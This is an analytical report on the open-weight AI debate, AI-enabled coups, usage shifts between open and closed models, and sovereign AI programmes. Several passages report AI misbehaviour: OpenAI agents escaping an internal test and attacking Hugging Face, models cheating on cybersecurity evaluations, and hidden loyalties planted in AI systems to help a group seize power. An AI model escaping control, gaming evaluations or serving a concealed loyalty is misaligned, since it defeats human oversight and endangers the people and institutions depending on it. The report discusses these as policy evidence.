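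Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the objection about attackers more seriously. He calls his position d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, provided they don't require people to hand more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, cheap home tests for new viruses and open-source vaccines.

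In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues against central control partly because the centre is often a source of risk itself. He gives the example of the World Health Organization, which was slow to accept that Covid spreads through the air. He also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules. He is nearly as critical of people who promote decentralised AI without caring about defence. If attacking is easier than defending, he argues, a decentralised world faces either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power.

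Buterin's proposals therefore include measures that many open-source advocates would dislike. He would make people legally liable for harm done with AI, starting with users, and would consider extending this to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into. If liability proved insufficient, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips might stop working unless international bodies signed a weekly authorisation, which would apply to every chip or none. Consumer devices would be exempt. He expects the strongest models to be closed anyway, and d/acc does not depend on publishing them.

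*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how a small group could use AI to seize power, though it doesn't recommend open release as the answer. They point out that coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to themselves into their systems, which would stay hidden until armed forces or ministries were using them. A few insiders could also keep superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy to themselves and use them before anyone else caught up.

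Their safeguards include rules that bar labs and governments from such uses, audits for secret loyalties, and stronger oversight of the companies. They want labs to share their most capable systems with several independent parties, and governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. A lab could let a legislature, a court and a rival agency use the same model as the president without publishing the weights.

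Open weights would help with only some of this. Researchers could look for planted loyalties in a published model, with the limits described above. But a group that plans to seize power is unlikely to publish the model it intends to use, and older open models would constrain the group only if they were nearly as capable. Wide release also gives small groups abilities that once required a large organisation, such as disabling a country's communications at a chosen moment. Such abilities might be more useful to a plotter outside government than to a legislature.

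Amodei accepts part of the concern. In August he wrote that AI tends to concentrate power, but he blamed scaling laws (the finding that models get better as developers spend more resources on building them) rather than regulation. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thinks open weights help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity. He would rather constrain the labs through courts and other institutions, including a body like FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

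Amodei's point about computing power is a good one. A laptop owner and a data centre owner can download the same model, but only the data centre owner can run a million copies. However, Amodei runs one of the companies that he wants institutions to constrain, and it spent much of 2026 in court with its own government. A judge blocked the designation before her, so institutions can restrain power. But she was restraining the state, and the dispute gives little evidence about whether the same institutions could restrain a lab.

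### Competition and bargaining power

The signatories of Microsoft's letter also make an economic argument. Most organisations cannot afford to train a strong model from scratch. With published weights, many more of them can build products, and any hosting company can offer the same model. Customers can then use a cheap model for routine work, pay for a frontier model only when they need one, and leave a supplier who treats them badly. The signatories expect prices to fall and the gains from AI to reach factories, farms and small shops as well as a few labs.

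A customer who could plausibly switch to an open model may get better terms from a closed lab without ever switching. This argument needs weaker assumptions than the others, because it doesn't require anyone to be able to read the weights and it allows open models to be months behind the best closed ones. Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, made this point about Chinese models, saying they could "apply some price pressure" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

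But open weights introduce competition mainly where they replace a closed model. A firm that drops OpenAI for a free model still has to rent or buy chips, and Nvidia and the large cloud companies supply most of them. Some of the bargaining power that labs lose would go to these suppliers rather than customers. Developers also need a reason to fund the next model. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that closed and open models complement each other, partly because companies that control how people use their models have a strong incentive to keep improving them. The signatories don't claim that open models should replace closed ones, and they want public policy to widen access to computing and fund shared training data.

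Competition could also make AI less safe, because a lab with rivals a few months behind has a reason to rush its tests. Advocates mostly don't discuss this risk. Howard thinks concentration lowers safety because dominant companies chase larger profits.

### Commercial interests on both sides

Nearly everyone in the July debate stood to gain from the policy they preferred. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that the launch signatories included chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators and venture funds, and that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. That last point is true only if one ignores resellers, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. Nvidia has the clearest interest. Its chips run both open and closed models, and Shepard (2026) points out that open weights could raise chip sales by spreading the use of AI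 around the world. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and wants them to be cheap and easy to adapt.

On the day of the launch, Constantin observed that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would gain most from a crackdown. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google then signed over the weekend, although both mainly offer closed models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI was more worried about the government deciding which models companies may sell, weeks after the June order against Anthropic. Signing also required little of the two companies. Shivam reports that neither joined the alliance, whose members contribute tools and research. Google already publishes a smaller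 family of open-weight models, called Gemma.

Anthropic did not sign the letter and sells no open-weight model, so its caution about open weights also serves its commercial interests. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. The company has a more direct interest in distillation, where a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs. In June it complained to the US Senate Banking Committee about operators it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. It said they had opened some 25,000 fake accounts and sent Claude 28.8 million queries over six weeks, according to Shivam. Alibaba denied the accusation. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful cases. Amodei says he agrees about targeted remedies, but he also wants the government to crack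 down on industrial-scale operations, some of which produce open models that compete with Anthropic's.

These interests are a reason to discount each side's confidence, especially on unsettled questions such as whether attackers or defenders gain more, but they don't make the arguments wrong. Howard was defending open models in 2023, long before Nvidia's chief executive made them the subject of his first post on X, and Amodei had expressed his concerns about biology before the July letter.

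### Do the July events support the advocates?

Advocates of open and decentralised AI say that in July a closed model broke out and an open one helped the victim. That is roughly true, but it doesn't show that an open model of equal capability would have been safer.

OpenAI's agents escaped during a test inside the company, which had removed their usual safeguards. If OpenAI had planned to publish the prototype's weights, it would have wanted to run much the same test first, in the same insecure environment, and the agents would presumably have escaped in the same way. Publication would have added another danger, because anyone could then have run the model without safeguards, and OpenAI could not have deactivated every copy. The open models of July 2026 may have avoided such an incident simply because they were less capable. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over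 Open-Source AI*, put them three to six months behind and reported that many people expected worse hacks once they caught up.

The incident supports the complaint that outsiders can't see what happens inside a closed lab. OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs for weeks, and Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only when OpenAI said so. But the failure was in how OpenAI ran its tests, and publishing weights would not have revealed that. Outside inspectors working on site might have revealed it. METR and Redwood Research learned a great deal about the agents' behaviour by arrangement with OpenAI, but only after the attack.

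More scrutiny of the model probably would not have been enough either. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that every model it ever tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, according to Forlini. An outside body with special access could therefore find the tendency behind the July attack without any public release. The institute published its finding on the day OpenAI confirmed its models' role, too late to warn Hugging Face. But a rule requiring prompt disclosure would fix that delay more directly than open weights would.

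GLM 5.2 did not need to match the attackers' abilities, because its job was to sort through a log afterwards. Its use shows that defenders benefit from a competent open model, which is a narrower claim than the alliance makes. It is weak evidence that defenders need open models at the frontier, where Amodei's objections are strongest.

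## Did users and companies move to open models after the incidents?

Developers who can switch models easily used far more open-weight AI at the end of 2026 than at the start. But this growth was well under way before the June cut-off and apparently did not speed up afterwards, so cheaper and better models are a more likely explanation than distrust. Most ordinary users and paying businesses stayed with the American labs, including OpenAI, whose agents had escaped.

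Nobody counts all AI use. The available figures cover particular groups, such as developers on one marketplace, people who install an app, or American firms that use one brand of corporate card. A company that left OpenAI after July might therefore appear in one set of figures but not the others.

### Developers on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers use a single API to send requests to hundreds of competing models, paying by the token without a contract with the labs. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, puts its users at more than five million developers. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* estimates that marketplaces of this kind carry less than 10% of the world's tokens. The research firm YipitData found that OpenRouter's users move to cheaper models much faster than other customers. A shift away from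 closed labs would probably show up there first, but so would a response to a price cut.

Chinese labs' models accounted for 75% of tokens on OpenRouter over two weeks in late November and 73% in the week ending in early December, according to CNBC figures reported in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. American labs' share was 17% and then 19%. Chinese share is a rough stand-in for open-weight share because Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the platform's ten most used in August, and Chinese labs had built seven of those eight.

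Much of the shift to Chinese models happened before the incidents. Chinese models had about 10% of OpenRouter's tokens in early January and 36% in late April, UK Investor Magazine reports. They already held the top four places by the third week of March, according to Lv (2026), *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*. In the last week of June they had 48%, against 32% for American models, according to CNBC figures cited by the Japanese editor 一色 in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも*. The Chinese share rose by about 38 points in the six months before the escape and by about 25 in the five months after it. These shares come from different trackers, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no sign that the incidents set off a rush.

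Weekly counts in the Chinese press allow a second check. SUFE covers a spring week ten weeks before the cut-off. The counts for later weeks come from *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026), *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026).

| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Leading Chinese models (trillions) | Chinese share of all tokens | Source |
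|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March to 5 April | 27 | 12.96 | 48% | SUFE |
| 7 to 13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 48% | Yicai Global |
| 5 to 11 October | 172 | 86.74 | 50% | Chu |
| 16 to 22 November | 210 | 111.16 | 53% | Yicai Global |

The Chinese share was the same in September as in early April, although both incidents happened in between. Use of the leading American models also grew, to about six times as many tokens in the October week as in the April one, because the whole platform had expanded.

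These shares are lower than CNBC's because they seem to leave out smaller models. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) explains that OpenRouter's chart names only the nine largest vendors each week and groups the rest under "Others". This makes the counts volatile. In the October week, Chinese tokens rose 51% and American tokens 17%, while the platform's total rose by less than 4%. The unnamed group must therefore have shrunk by about 26 trillion tokens, presumably because some models moved into the named group. The Chinese share one week earlier works out at only about 35%. If regrouping can move a share 15 points in a week, these data can't show whether an incident shifted it by two or three.

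The timing doesn't support the distrust explanation much either. Yicai counted 30 straight weeks of Chinese lead by 22 November, so the run began around the start of May. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported on 18 July that five Chinese open-weight models held the top five places. OpenAI did not reveal its role in the Hugging Face attack until three days later. Among American companies on the platform, Chinese models processed a record 58% of tokens in July, according to 一色. Their share reached 63% in the first week, so it must have been lower on average over the rest of the month, when the break-in became public.

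That first week of July came after the cut-off, so the June order could have pushed some American firms towards models that the US government could not switch off. But in the week of the order, Anthropic was still the only American company in OpenRouter's top five. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* lists three Claude models among the ten most used, all older versions that the order did not affect.

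The pattern is similar at a second gateway, run by the web-hosting company Vercel, which lets customers reach many models through one connection. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. With only these two figures, we can't tell how much of the rise came after June.

### Why tokens overstate the shift in money

Developers can send most of their tokens to cheap models while spending most of their money on expensive ones. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold while spending rose 7.6-fold, according to the company's own accounts, as reported by UA.News. The average price per token therefore fell by about 83%.

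Such a fall can happen because sellers cut the price of a given model or because customers shift work to models that were already cheaper. The totals don't distinguish between these causes. They also leave out free models and don't show which models have open weights.

A lab's share of tokens can fall without any loss of revenue. Sinolytics, a consultancy that follows China, gives list prices of $0.28 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. At those prices, a developer who buys 10 million output tokens a month, all from Claude, spends $250. If she then uses DeepSeek for a new task, sorting customer emails, that takes 90 million output tokens a month, she spends about $25 more. DeepSeek now has 90% of her tokens and 9% of her spending. Anthropic's share of her tokens has dropped from 100% to 10%, but she still spends $250 a month on Claude.

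In August, after both incidents, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the spending. The average Anthropic token therefore cost about seven times as much as the average token from other providers. Customers were still paying that premium even though Anthropic's newest models had been unavailable for almost three weeks in June.

Free offers also distort the token counts. Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in weekly tokens to free access to two models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers can try a free model without deciding much about whom to trust.

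Cheap tokens may have started to replace expensive ones by autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that in the latest four-week comparison, paid tokens rose 39% while spending hardly changed. It also reports that the price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%, dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, to mid-November. At 1, the extra use only just makes up for the lower price. Spending would stay flat if customers were moving some existing work to cheaper models, in which case frontier labs were losing business. But the change came in the autumn, months after the incidents, so they are an unlikely cause.

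### Apps, websites and downloads

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, used broader measures than OpenRouter and found American products still far ahead among people who use chatbots directly. According to UA.News, American models received more than 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025. American apps had 81% of downloads in the third quarter of 2026, which includes the weeks after the escape.

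The website figure predates both incidents, so it can only serve as a baseline. It agrees with *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study of website visits in 135 countries for the American research organisation RAND, which put the American share at about 93% in the same month. Visits measure how often people open a site, whereas OpenRouter measures the amount of text processed. A programmer whose AI agent repeatedly rereads a large code base may use more tokens in an afternoon than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year, but would hardly appear in the website data.

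Chinese apps have gained some ground among consumers, but this trend also began before the incidents. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is a liberal German organization, counted 1.35 billion downloads of American AI apps and 205 million of Chinese ones, and noted that the Chinese apps had been catching up since mid-2025. Few Europeans installed the app from Mistral, the best-known European alternative. It had 1.26 million downloads, almost 87% of them in the European Union, and even in France, Mistral's home country, more people downloaded Elon Musk's Grok.

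Using a Chinese app is also a poor substitute for running an open model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but someone who installs its app still sends their questions to DeepSeek's servers, just as a ChatGPT user sends them to OpenAI's. Developers on OpenRouter mostly rent open models from hosting companies instead of running their own copies, so their questions also go to another company's servers.

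Hugging Face downloads come closer to measuring how many people want their own copy of a model. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, but that period ends before the cut-off. Newer download counts would still be an imperfect measure of use, because a bank may download a model once and run it for a year, while an automated test system may download the same file every night.

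### Moving from one closed lab to another

A customer who loses trust in one lab can switch to another closed lab, which is usually less work than running an open model. The best evidence comes from Ramp, a corporate card company that can see what tens of thousands of American businesses pay for. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that 40.6% of these businesses paid OpenAI in October 2026, the same share as a year earlier. The share that paid Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% over the same period.

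Those twelve months include the Pentagon dispute, the cut-off and the escape. The government blacklisted Anthropic and then forced it to switch off its newest models, but its share of business customers nearly tripled. Some firms may have admired its refusal to give way to the Pentagon, and others may have avoided OpenAI after July. But Ramp's payment data doesn't show why firms chose Anthropic, and a strong product would produce the same rise. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was billed by usage, which suggests that its customers were running large amounts of work through its models. Firms seldom do that just to show support.

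OpenAI's unchanged share also means that Anthropic did not grow mainly at OpenAI's expense. On balance, Anthropic's new customers added Claude to what they already used or had paid neither company before. The two share figures are a year apart, so they could hide a rise before July and a fall after it. However, OpenAI said its annualised revenue, which projects the current pace over a full year, grew by more than 70% in the third quarter. It also said that its business from large organisations doubled and that it now has 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI published these numbers while it was looking for investors, but even much lower figures would not suggest that customers were leaving because of a control failure.

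Ramp's index counts every business equally, so a few of the biggest spenders could leave without moving it, even though the top 1% account for 80% of the money spent on tokens, as Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026) reports. Total token spending among Ramp's customers jumped 42% in July, the month of the escape, and then stayed almost flat for two months. Spending on Anthropic's tokens fell 13% in September. It is hard to see why big customers reacting to the incidents would spend so much more in July and then cut back on Anthropic rather than OpenAI two months later.

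Developers also switch between closed labs over price and performance. Google overtook Anthropic in daily spending on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026 after it released Gemini 4 Neon, according to HeadTopics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に*. Neon matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming index at about half the cost per task. Some developers used both, planning with Neon and finishing with Claude because it checked its code more carefully.

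### Price, quality and distrust

New models came out at the same time as the incidents, so their effects are hard to separate. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, within days of Hugging Face's disclosure. The following week, people downloaded the Kimi app more than 930,000 times, three times as many as the week before, according to estimates by the market research firm Sensor Tower reported in Fortune (2026). US downloads rose nearly fivefold, to about 86,000. These counts would include both people who wanted a Chinese alternative after reading about the attack and people who had heard that K3 was good.

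K3 had attractions unrelated to the incidents. It led one ranking of models' programming ability in August, and a million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost $18, against $35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $60 for Claude Fable 5, 一色 reports. The venture capitalist Tunguz found that demand for open models on OpenRouter tends to jump when new ones launch and then settle at a higher level than before. GLM 5.2 came out in June, the month of the cut-off, and its daily token volume on Vercel's gateway rose about 27-fold in a week. The Vercel manager who gave that figure said price was becoming the deciding factor, because customers now send work that doesn't need the best model to the cheapest one that can do it.

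Companies that talk about switching mostly cite cost. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive said saved millions of dollars. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* puts the saving at 90% and quotes Airbnb's chief executive, who called Alibaba's Qwen models "fast and cheap". An earlier Lowy Institute article, *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*, also put cost ahead of raw capability.

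In June, businesses had a new reason to care about cost. American AI companies were moving them from flat subscriptions to token-based billing, and they could suddenly see what each tool cost. NDTV Profit, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta limited AI use or steered employees towards cheaper models. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, thinks simpler models could do perhaps most of the work companies now give to frontier models. He said that in its own programming tool, Ramp is happy to wait 10% longer to pay half as much.

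Ecosia, a German search engine, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that customers will pay for independence. It replaced models from Mistral, a European supplier under European law, with Chinese ones because Mistral's did not meet its needs. Its chief executive said the change halved costs and improved overall performance, according to DCNews. A company worried mainly about foreign control would have had good reason to stay with Mistral. When Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, was asked whether firms should accept a worse price or weaker performance for the sake of sovereignty, he said that competitiveness, quality and sovereignty need not conflict, but they did for Ecosia.

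The stated reasons are not conclusive, because price is an easy reason to give a reporter. A firm that left an American lab because it feared another government order might not want to say so publicly, especially if it still bought other American services. Price and distrust can also both contribute to a decision. A hospital may have wanted an independent model for years but switched only once a cheap one was good enough.

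Surveys could separate these motives by asking people who left closed models why they did. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers in 2026 and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. The share of developers with closed models in finished products was 12 percentage points higher than the share with open ones. Mozilla and SlashData asked why developers had given up open models, but not why they had given up closed ones. Developers who had left open models mostly blamed the work of running them. Among all developers, the most common difficulties were the cost of computing (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

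Western Europe and South America were the only two regions where more developers used closed models than open ones, even though European governments talk a lot about dependence on American technology. The developers' answers suggest they don't act on this concern because someone has to buy the computers and keep the system running.

When customers do mention trust, they are often worried about Chinese suppliers. News' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on advanced AI, told CNBC that customers wanted American open-weight models because they were unsure about security, regulation and continued access to foreign ones. He was launching such a model, so he had an incentive to say there was demand for it. Still, his account shows that fear of losing access can also put American firms off Chinese models, since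 Washington might restrict their use.

Hosting companies have noticed the same worry. When Ollama, which makes software for running models locally, added Kimi K3 to its cloud service in August, it advertised that the servers were in the United States and Europe and kept no customer data. That addresses the concern for Ollama's customers, but not for those who send their data directly to the Chinese developer. In November the security firm Dragos said that unidentified parties had gained access to confidential data sent to MiniMax, one of the most used Chinese developers on OpenRouter, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

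Many users can't react to an incident because they don't know which model they are using. In March the company behind the programming tool Cursor launched Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within a day, a developer found the model's name in Cursor's network traffic, and the company admitted that it should have said so. Cursor's customers had moved to a Chinese open-weight model without choosing to, and many would have said in a survey that they used an American product.

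Usage figures would also miss the most cautious response to the June order. A firm that followed Hugging Face's advice to keep a model in reserve would download GLM 5.2, test it, and leave it on a server while still paying Anthropic or OpenAI every month. The spare copy would add nothing to token counts until the firm lost access to its usual supplier.

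## What do sovereign AI programmes build, and how much dependence do they remove?

By mid-2026, about a third of the world's countries were backing a sovereign AI project. Most of these projects build data centres or other computing infrastructure, usually with American technology. Governments that fund models more often adapt a foreign one than train their own. These projects remove some dependence, because a country that holds its own chips and weights can probably keep using them for years after a supplier stops selling to it. But it still needs foreign suppliers for the next generation of both.

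### Why governments want their own AI

The British think tank Chatham House compared the AI strategies of sixteen middle powers, the European Union, the United States and China, and found that security was a pressing reason for most of them. Part of the worry for American allies is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data, even data stored abroad. The Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that such laws put the country's control of its own data at risk.

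Other governments care more about industry or public services. Japan wants AI to make up for a shrinking workforce, and India wants it for health care and farming. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Singapore's SEA-LION exist because commercial models handle Southeast Asian languages and customs poorly. Some authoritarian governments have the related aim of controlling what chatbots tell their citizens.

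Even before the June order, governments also feared losing access. CNAS (2026) wrote in February that many countries were hedging against the chance that Washington would change the rules or use their dependence as leverage. The order was an example of that risk, and it reportedly applied even to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*.

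These motives call for different purchases. A language programme may need only an American model with extra training in Indonesian, and a data centre creates construction work no matter who designed its chips. A programme can therefore achieve what its government wanted and leave the country just as exposed to a US government order as before.

### What counts as a sovereign project

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, counts a project as sovereign AI only if the government has made a documented commitment, such as a law or a contract, and contributed something material, such as money, land or computing time. The project must also serve a national interest, which can be security, the economy or culture. If the budget is disclosed, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. Otherwise, the researchers judge by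 the project's scale.

The index excludes the United States and China, as well as contracts that only buy access to a commercial model, such as ChatGPT subscriptions for a ministry's staff. Computing projects must be located in the country or region, but foreign companies may supply and even run the equipment as long as a public body is a party to the deal or helps pay for it.

This definition covers very different projects, and each is counted as a single project. One is Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion Sovereign AI Cloud, in which the American company Oracle provides the cloud service on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Another is a shared computing centre at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million, where British and Canadian public bodies are the listed funders.

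CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 launched in the previous six months, so growth may have peaked. Ten countries, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay, entered the index for the first time.

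Infrastructure made up 80% of the new projects, up from 62% in the six months before, while data projects made up 5%. This is probably because a government can order a data centre more easily than it can assemble a team able to train a good model. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Nvidia sells predesigned data centres, which it calls AI factories, that can in some cases be running within 90 days.

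Most countries are doing little. Forty percent of those in the index back just one project, and only a handful, including India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes in computing, models and data. The ten biggest spenders account for roughly 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. CNAS cautions that these totals mix money already spent with money that governments have only announced.

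Counting only finished machines gives a different ranking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, while the Middle East and North Africa had only 3. The Gulf states may be building a few very large sites, or much of what they have announced may not exist yet.

### Adapting a foreign model or training one from scratch

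A government can build a national model from another developer's open-weight base model. Its engineers train the base model further on a large collection of national text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. This costs a fraction of what a new model would, because the base model has already learned grammar, facts and some reasoning.

Training from scratch means starting with random weights. SK Telecom's consortium trained A.X K1 this way on about 10 trillion tokens of text, using up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days in the main phase of training.

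Three-fifths of the foreign base models in the index are American. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25 projects that name their base, and France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second. Chinese models were nearly absent before 2025 and now appear in projects from six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen. Kazakhstan built its national model with technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a base whose weights are not public. That would make Kazakhstan more dependent on its supplier than the other five countries, because anyone can keep a copy of Qwen.

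Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, examines the model projects more closely, using data up to January 2026. The Emirati model K2-Think, built on Qwen, came out a few months after the country agreed to host a giant data centre for OpenAI, so the same government was drawing on both Chinese and American AI. European governments talked a great deal about independence in 2025, yet the index shows no new project based on Mistral after Poland's PLLuM that February. New European projects increasingly trained models from scratch instead.

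Chavez also worried about the supply of open models. In the spring, Meta said its newest model was not suitable for open release, and Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach to Qwen. Meta has since published an open version, Muse Spark Open, but a country that adapts a foreign model still depends on its developer for better versions. Indonesia can run its Llama-based model for as long as it likes, but Meta decides whether to release a better Llama for Indonesia's next model.

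Some governments train models from scratch because they don't want to rely on such decisions. According to CNAS, the number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, and they now make up about 40% of model projects. Its interactive index lists 21 of roughly 63, or a third. The gap may come from different ways of counting projects that both adapt an existing model and train a new one.

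All of the models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (weights), whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Size is only a rough guide to quality, but a fortyfold gap is hard to make up with better training. Sovereign programmes do add to the supply of open-weight models, since 43 of the 50 language-model projects Chavez counted had published their weights or promised to. A country without a supercomputer could adapt a Swiss or Indian model instead of an American one.

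### Apertus in the Canton of Ticino

Switzerland's Apertus is one of the better documented cases. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions in September 2025, along with the weights, training data and code. Their paper, *Apertus* (2026), reports training on 15 trillion tokens from about 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English.

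The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino wanted to translate official documents between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. Staff could use online services such as DeepL, but had to follow data protection rules and remove personal details by hand where necessary. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how a local company, Artificialy, built a replacement by fine-tuning the smaller Apertus model on translation data, ending with human translations and human feedback. The model runs on chips in the canton's own data centre, and about 100 employees were due to try it first.

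Artificialy tested several models and reported these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, before fine-tuning | 90% |
| Meta's Llama Scout | 91.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 92% |
| Apertus 8B, after fine-tuning | 94% |

CNAS cites this case as an example of a Swiss model translating confidential documents better than Llama Scout. That is true of the fine-tuned version, but EPFL doesn't mention any fine-tuning of Llama. Before fine-tuning, the small Apertus model scored lower than Llama, so the test mostly shows that fine-tuning helps. A fine-tuned Llama might have scored 94% or better. Artificialy also ran the test itself and was selling the result.

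The canton gained confidentiality because its documents no longer leave the building, but any open-weight model on the same machines would have provided that. Artificialy's tool had previously used Mixtral, a French model whose weights are also public and which nobody could have withdrawn either. With Apertus, the canton also learned how its model was made. Rudi Belotti, who heads user support at the canton's computing centre, said that a public administration should use ethical software and that with Apertus he could be sure about the training data. A canton answerable to its voters may reasonably value that, but it is a different benefit from independence.

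Apertus gave up some general ability. At its launch, the larger model usually scored below Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and OLMo 2 32B on knowledge and reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. OLMo 2 32B also comes with its data and code and has less than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus model, so openness alone can't explain the shortfall. Spreading the training over so many languages may be part of the reason. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) recalls that some early users called Apertus "unusable", and finds that a year after the launch, weaknesses on key tasks still made it hard for Apertus to compete.

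Its developers accept this. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The second release, in July 2026, added images and audio and improved the model's reasoning. It also did much better at Romansh, a national language with only tens of thousands of speakers, which commercial labs have little reason to work on. Bilingual raters gave its translations from German 77.1 points out of 100, compared with 51.8 for the first version, according to a Swiss news report, *Lia Rumantscha*.

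Schlag's team is now training Apertus 2.0 for release in 2027. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that it will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure, so the capacity of one public supercomputer limits its size. The team also lacks the millions of everyday conversations from which commercial labs learn what users want. Since September, people who use Apertus through the Swiss company Proton have been able to donate their conversations.

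### What an American order could still stop

If Washington went further than it did in June and barred American companies from supplying AI products to Switzerland, Ticino's translation tool would keep running, because the weights and the chips are in the canton's data centre. The canton would have difficulty later, when it needed new chips, because its machines wear out and newer models may need better ones.

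Nearly every sovereign data centre depends on American technology. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, and American companies also supply servers or cloud software for most projects. Changing supplier is expensive because software written for Nvidia's chips needs extensive rewriting to run on others. The obvious rivals, AMD and Intel, are also American. Meinhardt and colleagues note that US export controls on Nvidia chips considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Japan's Rapidus and France's SiPearl are working on domestic chips, but CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

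Some countries may be relying less on other countries. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in the latest update, and is about half among projects launched since January. But these projects can still run on imported chips, and governments may have become less willing to name their suppliers.

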